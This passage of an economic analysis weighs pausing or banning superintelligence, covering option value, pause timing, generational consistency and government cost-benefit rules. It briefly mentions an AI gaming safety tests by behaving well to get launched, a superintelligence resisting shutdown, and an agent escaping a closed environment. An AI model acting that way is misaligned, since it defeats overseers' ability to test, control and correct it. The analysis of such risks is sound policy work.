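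Houlden shows that a pause is not always worthwhile for people who want faster growth. In one example, AI brings 30% growth with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a six-month pause reduces that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only if the value of extra consumption falls slowly as people get richer and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. Otherwise, the harm from delay outweighs the gain in safety. Houlden originally found few cases in which a longer pause would help, but in August 2025 he reported an error in the code, and the corrected results include worthwhile pauses that the original results did not.

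## Allowing for irreversibility and the value of keeping options open

Even someone who cares only about the average outcome can have a good reason to put off a gamble, because they may know more about the odds later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced option value to account for this in decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied it to a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The government could keep the forests and still build the road ten years later, but it could not get them back after felling them. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are neutral about risk.

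Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version. Planners who wait find out what each choice is worth before they decide again. If *D* is the future value of developing the land and *K* the future value of keeping it wild, then

option value = E[max(*D*, *K*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*K*]),

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is what planners get if they learn which choice is better and then make it. The second is what they get if they make whichever choice looks better on average today. The difference is never negative, because planners can always ignore what they learn.

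### A 30-year wait

Suppose that a successful superintelligence is worth 100, a permanent ban 10 and a catastrophe 0, and that building it has a 60% chance of being safe. Building it now is worth 60 on average. Suppose also that in 30 years researchers will know for certain whether it is safe. If it is, developers build it and everyone gets 100. If not, the restriction stays and everyone gets 10. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10, or 64.

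The option value is 4, the difference in value between waiting and building now. Making the restriction permanent from the start would lose far more, reducing the value from 64 to 10.

The figure of 64 leaves out any loss from delay, but that loss is small for a longtermist. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, the 30-year wait is still worth about 62. At that rate, waiting is better than building now as long as the answer arrives within about 65 years.

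People alive today lose much more from delay. At Bostrom's constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, only 47% of them survive the 30 years. The others live and die as they would under a permanent ban. On average, waiting is worth 0.53 × 10 + 0.47 × 64, or about 35, compared with 60 from building now. They should wait only if they would learn the answer within about three years, or about ten years if we use the actual death rate of 0.8%.

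Option value can be positive even when waiting is a mistake. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected another economist who had confused option value with the overall advantage of waiting. They quote Arrow and Fisher's original paper, which says that an irreversible action can still be the right one. Irreversibility counts against the action, but its benefits may outweigh that.

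### Learning by building

The example assumes that researchers can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building it. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, as opposed to dependent learning, in which only development produces the information. For instance, an oil company may have to drill off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil there. If planners can learn only by developing, they have a stronger reason to do some development now.

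The amount of development needed to get the information matters just as much. The oil company might learn enough from one exploratory well. Similarly, if experiments on weaker AI systems could show whether superintelligence would be safe, developers could build those systems and stop there. But if they could find out only by launching superintelligence itself, they would learn the answer too late to prevent a catastrophe.

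*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that society learns about both by developing it and by waiting. Restraint today has option value because regulators can halt development later if they learn that the technology is too dangerous. The paper favours an adaptive speed limit, a cap on development that regulators adjust as they learn. It also concludes that the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

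That is good evidence that developers learn by building, but weaker evidence that continuing was the right decision, because a bad gamble can still turn out well. The next systems may also be more dangerous than the last.

A ban on all advanced AI work would prevent most learning by building. If the ban were also permanent, researchers could still learn by waiting, but nobody could act on a discovery that superintelligence was safe.

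### What can be undone

A superintelligence might be able to stop anyone from switching it off, and nobody can reverse human extinction, but a legislature can repeal a ban. This difference is a reason to prefer restricting superintelligence when restricting it and allowing it otherwise look about equally good.

But restrictions have irreversible effects too. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD points out that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the damage it is meant to prevent, as when money is invested in equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. For a restriction on superintelligence, the main irreversible loss is the people who die before it ends.

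A 30-year pause keeps humanity's options open, but not Rosa's. Even without Alzheimer's disease, she could expect to live only about 19 more years, so the pause is final for her. Tom, who is not yet born, would be about 30 when it ended and could still have nearly all the benefits.

A pause could also make a later ban impossible. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms might keep improving while developers are not allowed to train new systems, so AI could advance in a sudden and more dangerous leap when the pause ended. In the extreme case, the pause would last until people could run a superintelligence on consumer hardware, and no government could control it after that. To keep the choice of a ban open, a pause therefore has to restrict more than the largest training runs.

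If a pause comes too early and people conclude that it was pointless, they may refuse another one when they need it.

### How a pause could become permanent

Bostrom thinks the risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it and why. A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to make its system safer. This kind of pause usually ends when a rival catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But it is also likely to be short, because the leading companies are only months apart.

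A government moratorium could last longer. He expects one that officials adopted for practical reasons to be easier to lift than one brought about by a political movement that stigmatised the idea of superintelligence. Once voters regard building superintelligence as shameful, a politician who wants to reopen the question has to overcome that stigma as well as the safety concerns.

An international ban with tight enforcement is the most likely to last, because no country could continue developing AI and embarrass the governments that had given it up by succeeding. If enforcement led to totalitarian control, the rulers could also keep the ban to justify their powers. Looser enforcement would avoid some of these problems, but development might then continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

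He suggests a less risky arrangement in which the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period if their projects were equally advanced. Inspectors would check that the biggest data centres were idle. Even so, both countries might keep extending the suspension.

Some evidence suggests that political decisions last. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) presents research by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who followed more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. Policies that narrowly passed had almost the same support as those that narrowly failed, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of the vote itself. Passing a policy raised the chance that it was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. For policies with wide support, the effect after a century may be about a quarter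 smaller, because many of them would have passed eventually anyway.

State policies are only a rough guide to how long a global treaty would last, since rivals might break it. But the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would be harder to amend than most laws, since every member would have to agree to any change. The same evidence suggests that a narrow decision not to restrict AI could last for decades.

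In the 30-year example, a chance *h* that the pause becomes permanent lowers the value of waiting from 64 to 64 − 54*h*. This is below 60 once *h* exceeds about 7%, even if the delay itself causes no loss. The next table shows how that limit changes with the chance that building is safe and the value of life under a ban.

| Chance that building is safe | Value under a ban | Build now | Wait and learn | Highest acceptable chance that the pause becomes permanent |
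|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 95 | 95.5 | 0.6% |
| 60% | 10 | 60 | 64 | 7% |
| 30% | 10 | 30 | 37 | 26% |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 80 | 67% |

Someone who thinks a ban would preserve half the value of success can accept a pause that will probably never end. Governments can make a pause less likely to become permanent by giving it an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they renew it. But it could then lapse before researchers have made superintelligence safe, because governments fail to agree on renewing it.

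### When it helps to give up an option

The formula for option value assumes that whoever chooses later will choose well. A future government might instead launch an unsafe system because a rival was about to do so, or because companies had persuaded it to ignore the evidence. A permanent ban could protect people from that mistake if it held.

This is a strong argument for someone who expects life under a ban to be nearly as good as success. If a ban is worth 99 instead of 10, waiting and then choosing correctly is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 99, or 99.6, which is only slightly better than banning superintelligence for good. The permanent ban is better if the chance that the later government will build superintelligence regardless of the evidence is more than about 1.5%.

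The argument fails if a ban is worth only 10 or 50. Even a government that was certain to ignore the evidence would get 60 on average by building in 30 years, assuming again that the delay itself loses no value. Justifying a ban that binds later decision-makers therefore requires showing both that they might be reckless and that the ban would preserve most of what superintelligence could offer.

### Pausing when the system is ready

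Bostrom prefers a late pause because he expects safety work to go fastest just after superintelligence is technically ready. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and theories. Once it is ready, they can experiment on the actual system under controlled conditions and may be able to use its abilities in their safety work.

At the rates he assumes, a 50% risk falls to about 26% in the first 1.3 years of the second phase. If safety work in the first phase reduces the risk by only 5% a year, the same reduction takes more than 12 years. This is why a short, late pause does so well in his calculations.

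Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up the first phase. If superintelligence would normally be ready in ten years and the starting risk is 50%, the best plan is to launch it 8.7 years before that date. Developers build the system immediately, if they can, and then pause for 1.3 years. If the starting risk is 99%, it is best to launch about 9 months after the normal date.

This model leaves out a drawback of speeding up the first phase. Once a superintelligence exists, somebody could steal it, copy it or launch it early. To keep a permanent ban possible, people would have to control that system and the knowledge of how to build it forever.

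### Letting tests decide

The late-pause calculations so far assume that the decision-maker knows how dangerous the system is. Bostrom's safety-testing model instead treats the risk when the system becomes ready as equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test every time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The chance that the system fails a test equals its current risk, so a system with a 40% risk fails 40% of the time.

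Once the first fifth of the risk is gone, the average risk is 40%. If the system passes the first test, the estimated risk falls to about 24%, and if it fails, it rises to about 64%. The decision-maker then either launches the system or keeps working. If they keep working, they choose again as more results arrive.

The next table gives the average wait under the best plan if the system is ready today and safety progress slows to 5% a year after the first 1.3 years.

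| Actual risk when the system is ready | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 years |
| 5% | 1.7 years |
| 20% | 2.7 years |
| 50% | 4.9 years |
| 80% | 7.3 years |
| 99% | 8.9 years |

Without tests, the best plan is to wait 3.9 years in every case. Testing lengthens the average wait to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety progress is faster in the later years, at 10% a year, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing leaves people better off in both scenarios, because they wait longer for systems that look dangerous and less for systems that look safe.

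The gains are only about 3% to 4% of total value, but Bostrom says this is partly because he assumes that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. They can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The model also assumes that a dangerous system fails tests in proportion to its danger. A system that behaved well during tests in order to be launched would pass too often, and the best plan would then launch it too early.

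He adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. In the earlier example, suppose a test passes 90% of safe systems and fails 80% of unsafe ones. If a system has a 60% chance of being safe before the test, failing lowers that to about 16%. Building it would then be worth 16 on average. If a permanent ban is worth 10, a decision-maker choosing between the two would build the system anyway, and the test would be worthless because no result could change the decision. If the ban were worth 50, they would reject every system that failed, and the test would raise the expected value from 60 to 73.

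Tool AI could make safety tests more valuable as well as improving life under a ban, because people with a good alternative to superintelligence would lose less by heeding a warning.

### Pausing early or late

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, gives reasons to pause earlier. Gan models the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a catastrophic loss of control. These figures are judgment-based estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

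In this model, every system is dangerous while it runs, and each step to a more capable one adds further danger. A pause avoids the danger of the next step but not the danger of the current system. Gan starts with a benchmark in which developers resume exactly the path they would otherwise have followed. A month of pause is then worth

*mA* − *w*,

where *A* is the danger still to come, *m* is the rate at which a month of research reduces it, and *w* is the danger from running the current system for that month. The paper measures danger so that a total of *A* gives a 1 − e^(−*A*) chance of catastrophe. A 75% chance corresponds to 1.386.

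At the start, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is 0.002, so a month of pause removes 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, of the danger. A month of pause removes less as development continues, because the current system becomes more dangerous and there is less danger ahead for new safety knowledge to prevent. After month 15.9, pausing makes a catastrophe more likely.

A 12-month pause at the beginning that moves computing power from capability research to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. A later pause can be better, but only under special conditions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start becomes useless by then, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2, which gives a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Higher productivity alone does not change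 the best starting date, and loss of knowledge alone moves it by only two months, for almost no gain.

Bostrom and Gan disagree partly because they make different assumptions about when a system becomes dangerous. Bostrom assumes that it does no harm until its launch, so researchers can safely study it for a year or more, while Gan assumes that it could escape during that study. The AI agent that escaped from OpenAI's closed environment in September 2026 is evidence for Gan's assumption, though it does not show that the danger is as large as it is in the model.

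The best time to pause also depends on how much safety research on today's systems will help with later ones. If most of it carries over, an early pause protects people throughout development. If researchers have to start again with each new system, they should save more of the pause for the end. A pause of a given length delays the benefits of superintelligence by about the same amount whenever it happens, so presentists and longtermists can agree on the timing even if they disagree on the length.

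Gan mainly considers a different kind of restriction, a ceiling on the monthly danger. Developers must slow down whenever they would exceed it, and they can speed up again as safety improves. This leaves more options open than a fixed pause, but the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In the paper's main example, research has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous to meet the ceiling. With the productivity the paper assumes, this takes at least 17 months, even if all computing power goes to safety.

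The minimum time needed to meet the ceiling is inversely proportional to the productivity of safety research. If research were a tenth as productive, it would take at least 14 years, and if it were a hundredth as productive, at least 143 years. In the second case, even if a regulator introduced the ceiling as a temporary measure, it would be a permanent ban for everyone alive today.

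## Checking whether later generations would reach the same verdict

A presentist today counts Rosa but not Ines, who will be born in 2090 if the ban goes ahead. By 2110 Rosa will be long dead, and a presentist would count Ines instead. The two presentists could both apply their view correctly and still disagree about the same ban.

Economists have studied a similar problem in the plans of a single person. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined someone who plans their spending for years ahead and is free to reconsider later. The plan is time-inconsistent if they will later want to abandon it even though everything has turned out as they expected. A government is not time-inconsistent by this definition if it lifts a ban because safety research went better than anyone predicted.

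Strotz traced the cause to how people discount the future. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason is as good in January as in August. But if they also care more about the champagne as the day gets closer, their priorities change just because time has passed. Strotz showed that people are sure to keep to their plans only if they discount at a constant yearly rate. They then give 1958 the same importance relative to 1957 whether they decide in 1956 or 1957.

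A presentist government could be inconsistent for another reason, which is that the people it counts keep changing.

### Why Bostrom's basic model is consistent

In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold for launching is a risk of about 19%. The formula for this threshold contains no dates, so the threshold is the same for every generation.

Suppose the risk starts at 50%. People deciding today would launch in 9.4 years. If the government asks again after five years, the risk is 30% and the best wait is another 4.4 years, so the launch date is the same. The date doesn't change even though about 12% of the original population has died by then and new people have been born, because everyone in the model has the same yearly chance of dying and the same amount to gain. The generations also agree under a constant discount rate; at 3%, each would launch at a risk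 of about 15%.

Real death rates rise with age, which makes the plan inconsistent. At the actual death rate of 0.8% a year, a government that always counts everyone alive would launch after about 19 years, at a risk of 6%. But today's population will be older by then, so its death rate will have risen. If that rate reached 1.1%, today's people would prefer to launch after about 16 years. By then, younger people would have joined the population and brought the average death rate back down, so the government would wait another three years.

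### How waiting could go on for ever

Bostrom describes in a footnote how the delay could become much longer. Suppose the people with influence over the launch are never very old or very sick, so it is in their interest to wait for decades. By the end of that time, others like them may have taken their place and have their own reasons to wait.

The next table estimates the size of this effect. It uses the same 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, with a death rate that is 0.1% at age 30 and doubles every eight years. It applies no discounting and assumes life is no better after a success.

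| Age of the people in charge | Wait they would plan for themselves | Actual wait if people of that age are always in charge |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 years | For ever |
| 30 | 22 years | 50 years |
| 40 | 17 years | 33 years |
| 50 | 13 years | 23 years |
| 60 | 8 years | 15 years |

People aged 30 today would want to launch in 22 years, when they will be 52 and their risk of death will be several times higher. But people who are 30 by then would want to keep waiting, and nobody would launch until the risk from launching was below 0.3%. People aged 20 would never launch, because their yearly risk of death is already as low as Bostrom assumes it would be after a success. If life were also twice as good after a success, even they would launch after about 64 years.

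Real governments include older people and can consider the interests of those who are dying, so the table exaggerates the problem. But it shows that a pause can become permanent even though everyone involved wants it to end eventually.

Hyperbolic discounting, which means discounting the near future much more steeply than the distant future, could have a similar effect. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain this only if it were about 50% a minute, which would be absurd for any other decision.

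Suppose a launch would lower people's welfare by 10 units in its first year, through fear and upheaval, and raise it by 15 units the year after. They give full weight to the current year and half weight to every later one. Launching now is worth −10 + 7.5, or −2.5, and launching next year is worth half of (−10 + 15), or 2.5. They therefore decide to launch next year, but when next year comes they do the same calculation and postpone again.

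Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, because some rival would go ahead. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A well-enforced global ban would remove the competition and might create such a body.

### Lifting a ban after its makers have died

Changes in the population can also end a ban. Suppose the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, and people discount future life at 3% a year. In Bostrom's model, the best wait is 76 years, by which time the risk is about 37%. The people who impose the ban gain almost nothing from its ending, because a launch in 76 years is worth, on average, less than two weeks of discounted life to each of them. Even that figure depends on the model's unrealistically high number of survivors.

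The people alive in 76 years would have far more at stake. Presentists among them would lift the ban, because launching at a 37% risk would give each person alive then 20.4 discounted years, compared with 18.2 if the ban continued. Without discounting, the figures would be 877 years and 40 years.

The founders of the ban have no stake in whether it continues after their deaths, so this is not quite a conflict between generations. The word "permanent" reflects what they wanted during their own lives, but it is no evidence that people in 2100 would be better off keeping the ban.

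Later generations might also lift a ban before superintelligence is safe enough for anyone who cares about humanity's survival. Binder warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. Suppose the risk is stuck at 50% and a presentist government that discounts at 3% maintains a ban. If a new technique cut the risk to 40%, and no further, the risk would fall below the government's break-even level of 44%. The government would then launch, raising the chance of extinction from AI from zero to 40%.

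### Could a presentist want the ban to be permanent?

Presentists can have a good reason to make a ban hard to repeal. They may fear that a reckless government will build superintelligence in 2050, when many people alive today could still die from it. But the longest confirmed human life lasted 122 years, so unless medicine improves greatly, a ban of about that length would protect people alive today as well as a permanent one.

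A permanent ban might be easier to enforce than a temporary one, because nobody would gain by stockpiling chips for the day it ended. However, few companies would prepare for the end of a 120-year ban either.

Presentists may want to commit their successors to ending the ban. Today's 30-year-olds want a launch in 22 years, but they can expect the next generation of 30-year-olds to postpone it. Today's group would do better with a law that lifted the ban automatically once the risk fell to an agreed level.

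Anyone who counts only the welfare of present people therefore has no reason to care what happens to the ban after the last of them dies. This is hard to accept. If a clause letting later generations repeal the ban would cost today's taxpayers one dollar, a strict presentist would have to leave it out, even if it might save billions of lives in 2150.

### Would earlier generations have gambled everything?

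Habryka raised a related objection in the discussion of Bostrom's paper. He said that, by the same analysis, earlier generations should have gambled everything on extremely slim chances of immortality, and that if they had, humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago.

We can test this with the break-even formula. Suppose people in 1800 had an average of 30 years left and were offered a gamble in which everyone would either die or live another 1,400 years. The break-even risk is 1 − 30/1,400, or about 98%, so they should accept if the chance of success is above 2.1%. They should refuse an alchemist's elixir with a one in a million chance of working. "Extremely tenuous" is therefore an exaggeration, but a presentist in 1800 would still have had to accept a 95% risk of ending human history.

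No earlier generation had a realistic chance of stopping ageing, and until recently none could have killed everyone by trying to. Humanity's survival is therefore no evidence that our ancestors rejected presentism. Habryka's objection works better as a thought experiment about who would lose from such a gamble. If people had taken it in 1800, nearly everyone born since would probably never have existed, and on a presentist view that would not have counted against taking it.

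Slow progress makes the problem worse. Suppose the risk is 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, people should launch immediately, because they would die long before waiting helped them much. If every generation waited, the risk would fall to 29% after 1,000 years and to about 0.5% after 5,000. But each generation would have the same reason to launch, so the first one able to launch would do so. All the generations would agree about when to launch, even though the result would be terrible for humanity as a whole.

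Discounting makes the objection less extreme. At a 3% rate, people in 1800 should have refused any gamble with a risk much above 50%. A presentist can also say that the gamble would have been right for people in 1800 and that we are lucky they never had the chance. This is consistent, but it means that presentists in different centuries must disagree about the same event, so presentism gives no single answer to whether humanity should take such a gamble.

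Habryka added that presentist reasoning might have greatly held back growth in the past, because it gives people no reason to build anything for those born after their deaths. Bostrom replied that governments may already take more from future generations than they spend on them, because they borrow so heavily to pay for current consumption. This suggests that presentism describes some real policies fairly well, but it does not make those policies right.

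### Necessitarians and longtermists

Necessitarianism barely changes the result, because for a decision this large it covers almost the same people as presentism. Ines does not count in 2026, but if a government in 2110 considers lifting the ban, she exists whatever it decides and counts fully. Necessitarian verdicts therefore change from one generation to the next much as presentist ones do.

Whatever the date, longtermists count everyone who might ever live. If they do not discount future welfare and their evidence turns out as expected, they can keep to the same plan for centuries. In the earlier example with a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other dangers, they would wait 38 years, until AI risk was about 1%. A longtermist in year 30 would still choose to wait the remaining eight years.

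Longtermists could still disagree with successors who do not share their view. If presentists took over and launched after 9.4 years, at a 19% risk, the expected value of the future would be about 81% of the value of success, compared with 95% if they had waited the full 38 years. Longtermists therefore have a reason to bind later governments to a strict safety standard.

Whether longtermists should go further and make the ban permanent depends on *B*, the share of the value of success that a ban would preserve. If *B* is 99%, a presentist launch at a 19% risk would lose much of what the ban had protected, so it would be worth trying to prevent any repeal. If *B* is 1%, even that premature launch is far better than a ban that nobody can lift. Unlike presentists, longtermists can have a reason to want the ban to outlast everyone alive today, but only if they are confident that civilization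 can do nearly as well without superintelligence.

### Binding later generations

Strotz described two things people can do when they expect to abandon a plan. One is to precommit by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them, as Odysseus does in the *Odyssey* passage that opens Strotz's paper, where he orders his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The other is to choose a plan that takes future disobedience into account.

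Precommitment is much harder for a generation than for Odysseus, who had a crew to keep him tied to the mast. Everyone who enforces the ban in 2150 will belong to the generation it is meant to restrain. The founders can require unanimous votes, dismantle chip factories and write penalties into treaties, but their successors can ignore or reverse these measures. A machine could go on enforcing the ban after its makers had died, but one powerful enough to control every government might itself be a superintelligence of the kind the ban forbids.

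A sensible founder would therefore follow Strotz's other strategy and assume that people will lift the ban if they come to think it gives up more than it gains. Even under a supposedly permanent ban, then, it is worth funding safety research and leaving a clear record of why the ban exists.

Even if precommitment worked, it might not be legitimate. Odysseus consented to the ropes that bound him, but people born in 2090 will not have consented to a ban imposed in 2026. Thomas Jefferson made a general version of this argument in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that long.

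Building superintelligence would also bind later generations, much more tightly than a ban would, because even a successful superintelligence might shape their world in ways they could never reverse. The objection to binding people without their consent therefore counts against both a permanent ban and an early launch, and favors a restriction that later generations can lift.

Haggstrom proposed that building superintelligence should require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and the same standard could apply to lifting a ban on it. He does not ask for everyone's consent because he thinks that would amount to a blanket prohibition, which even he considers a bit much. The unanimity rule in the treaty proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares would make a ban almost as hard to lift as if everyone had to consent. If a solid majority is enough for people alive today, it should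 also be enough for people in 2100, and one government should not be able to hold all of them to a decision made before they were born.

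## Running a government cost-benefit analysis

A finance ministry would list all the gains and losses from a permanent ban, put a price on each, discount the later ones and check whether the total is above zero. Most rich countries have official rules for this kind of cost-benefit analysis. A legislature could ban superintelligence without such an analysis, but US agencies have to do one for major regulations. The British government's manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013, last updated in October 2026), covers regulations as well as spending.

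### Pricing a small risk of death

Officials put a price on small changes in risk, not on any particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate this value from surveys and from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs.

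Each US agency sets its own value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million for analyses in 2024 dollars. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses a round $10 million, as do the calculations below.

British officials often price years of life instead. The Green Book values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, as Treasury minister Livermore (2025) confirmed in *Cost Benefit Analysis*, a written answer to Parliament. Forty more years in good health are therefore worth £2.8 million before discounting.

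Richer people will pay more to avoid the same risk of death, so the value assigned to reducing that risk rises with income. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) therefore say in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* that analysts must also show how costs and benefits fall on different populations. Using one average value per country gives its rich and poor citizens the same value, but still counts an American death for more than an Indian one.

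### The rules in force

The main American rulebook is Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003 and replaced in November 2023. President Trump then ordered OMB to bring back the old version. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB did so in February 2025, so agencies now follow the 2003 text. *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, from the environmental research group EDGI, mentions a legal objection to how the president made the change.

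The two versions differ on standing, or whose benefits count. Under the 2003 circular, agencies focus on citizens and residents of the United States and report effects on foreigners separately. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* notes that the 2023 version set out when agencies could consider global effects. Superintelligence could kill everyone on Earth, but an American analysis focused on citizens and residents would leave about 96% of those people out of its main total.

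They also differ on discounting. The 2003 circular sets two rates, 3% for effects on people's consumption and 7% for effects on private investment, and agencies normally report results at both. The British rate has changed too.

| Rules | Yearly discount rate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 circular | 3% and 7% | In force |
| US, 2023 circular | 2%, falling to 1.1% by 2164 | Withdrawn in 2025 |
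| UK, before October 2026 | 3.5%, then 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75 | Replaced |
| UK, since October 2026 | 3% headline rate | In force |

The long-term rates in the second row come from a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. OMB also published new discount rates in March 2026, but these are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building and do not apply to regulatory analysis (OMB 2026).

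Experts disagree about the American change. EDGI says that economists and philosophers widely support a 2% discount rate. But *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, written by one of the reviewers of OMB's 2023 draft, reports that most of the reviewers thought the new approach to discounting and standing was ill-advised.

The new British rate follows an independent review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, in which the economists Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. Ministers adopted the 3% headline rate and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026).

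These rates strongly affect the analysis of anything permanent. A dollar of benefit in 100 years is worth about 5 cents today at 3% and about a tenth of a cent at 7%. If a ban cost the same amount every year forever, the years after the first 50 would make up 23% of its total discounted cost at 3%, but only 3% at 7%.

### What one percentage point is worth

About 340 million people live in the United States, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would prevent 3.4 million deaths among them on average. At $10 million per death prevented, that is worth $34 trillion, slightly more than the country produces in a year. At the Department of Transportation's figure, it is worth $47 trillion.

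These totals assume that the catastrophe would otherwise happen immediately. If it would happen in ten years, the $34 trillion falls to $25 trillion at a 3% discount rate and $17 trillion at 7%. The calculation does not yet include foreigners or future generations.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley build on this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), arguing that governments can justify preventing catastrophes without appealing to longtermism, which might demand sacrifices that voters would never accept. They describe a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and that they expect to lower existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $3.4 trillion to Americans alone, more than eight times the cost.

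They add that a government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that took longtermism very seriously, because the cheap and effective measures pass either test. The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, because nobody can measure such a small change in the risk of something that has never happened. However, the package would still pass the cost-benefit test if it reduced the risk by an eighth as much.

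### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones starts with the Covid pandemic, when the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If AI is at least that dangerous, a similar sum looks reasonable. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year.

This leaves out whether the money would achieve anything, so his model includes it. People choose what share *s* of their income to spend on safety, and the best share satisfies

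*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *δ* is the risk and *v* is the value of people's remaining lives, measured in years of consumption. *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks *η* is probably above 0.01, *δ* is perhaps 1% and *v* is more than 180. Multiplying these low values (0.01 × 0.01 × 180) gives 0.018, so people should spend at least 1.8% of their income.

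In Jones's main example, the risk is 1% over ten years, and no amount of money could remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would reduce it to 0.75%. Even so, a rough version of the formula recommends spending 40% of GDP. Removing half the risk is worth 60% of GDP a year, and Jones subtracts 20 percentage points because spending is only partly effective. If the risk is 0.5%, the same method gives 10% (30% − 20%), and the exact answer is 8.3%.

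The subtraction also means the best amount to spend can be zero. If the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of spending were a fifth as large as in the example, people should spend nothing. Since nobody knows these numbers, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values.

| | Risk of 0–2%, only present people count | Same risk, plus a future population of equal size | Risk of 0–10%, only present people count |
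|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which people should spend at least 1% | 65% | 84% | 87% |
| Runs in which people should spend nothing | 33% | 15% | 13% |

Jones concludes that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of US GDP, is easy to justify even for people who care only about themselves. The averages support this less firmly than he suggests, because they depend on ranges he chose and the recommended spending is zero in a third of the runs in the first column.

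Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give a reason why people might spend less on preventing extinction as the danger grows. Someone who expects humanity to die out soon has less future to protect. With Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5%, avoiding death today gains a person 40 years on average. Adding a 1% yearly risk of extinction from any cause reduces that gain to 29 years. But this mainly weakens the case for partial measures. A ban that ended a 1% yearly risk for good would raise life expectancy from 29 years to 40, and one that ended a 2% risk would raise it from 22 to 40.

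In Jones's model, AI makes the economy grow rapidly no matter how much people spend on safety. He mentions slowing AI development and concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medical research as possible ways to reduce the risk, but he does not calculate their cost. An analysis of a permanent ban would consist mostly of estimating that kind of cost.

### What a ban gives up

Suppose that a successful superintelligence would add $90,000 a year to the average American's income, roughly doubling GDP per person. A ban would then cost each person $3.6 million in lost income over 40 years, or $1.6 million at a 3% discount rate.

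Superintelligence might also stop ageing, although much of that gain could come from tool AI instead, or never come. We can value the gain by spreading the $10 million over the years a person has left. At a 3% discount rate, a rejuvenated life has 79% more discounted years than an ordinary one, so the gain is worth $7.9 million.

| Discount rate | Doubled income | Living 1,400 years instead of 40 |
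|---|---|---|
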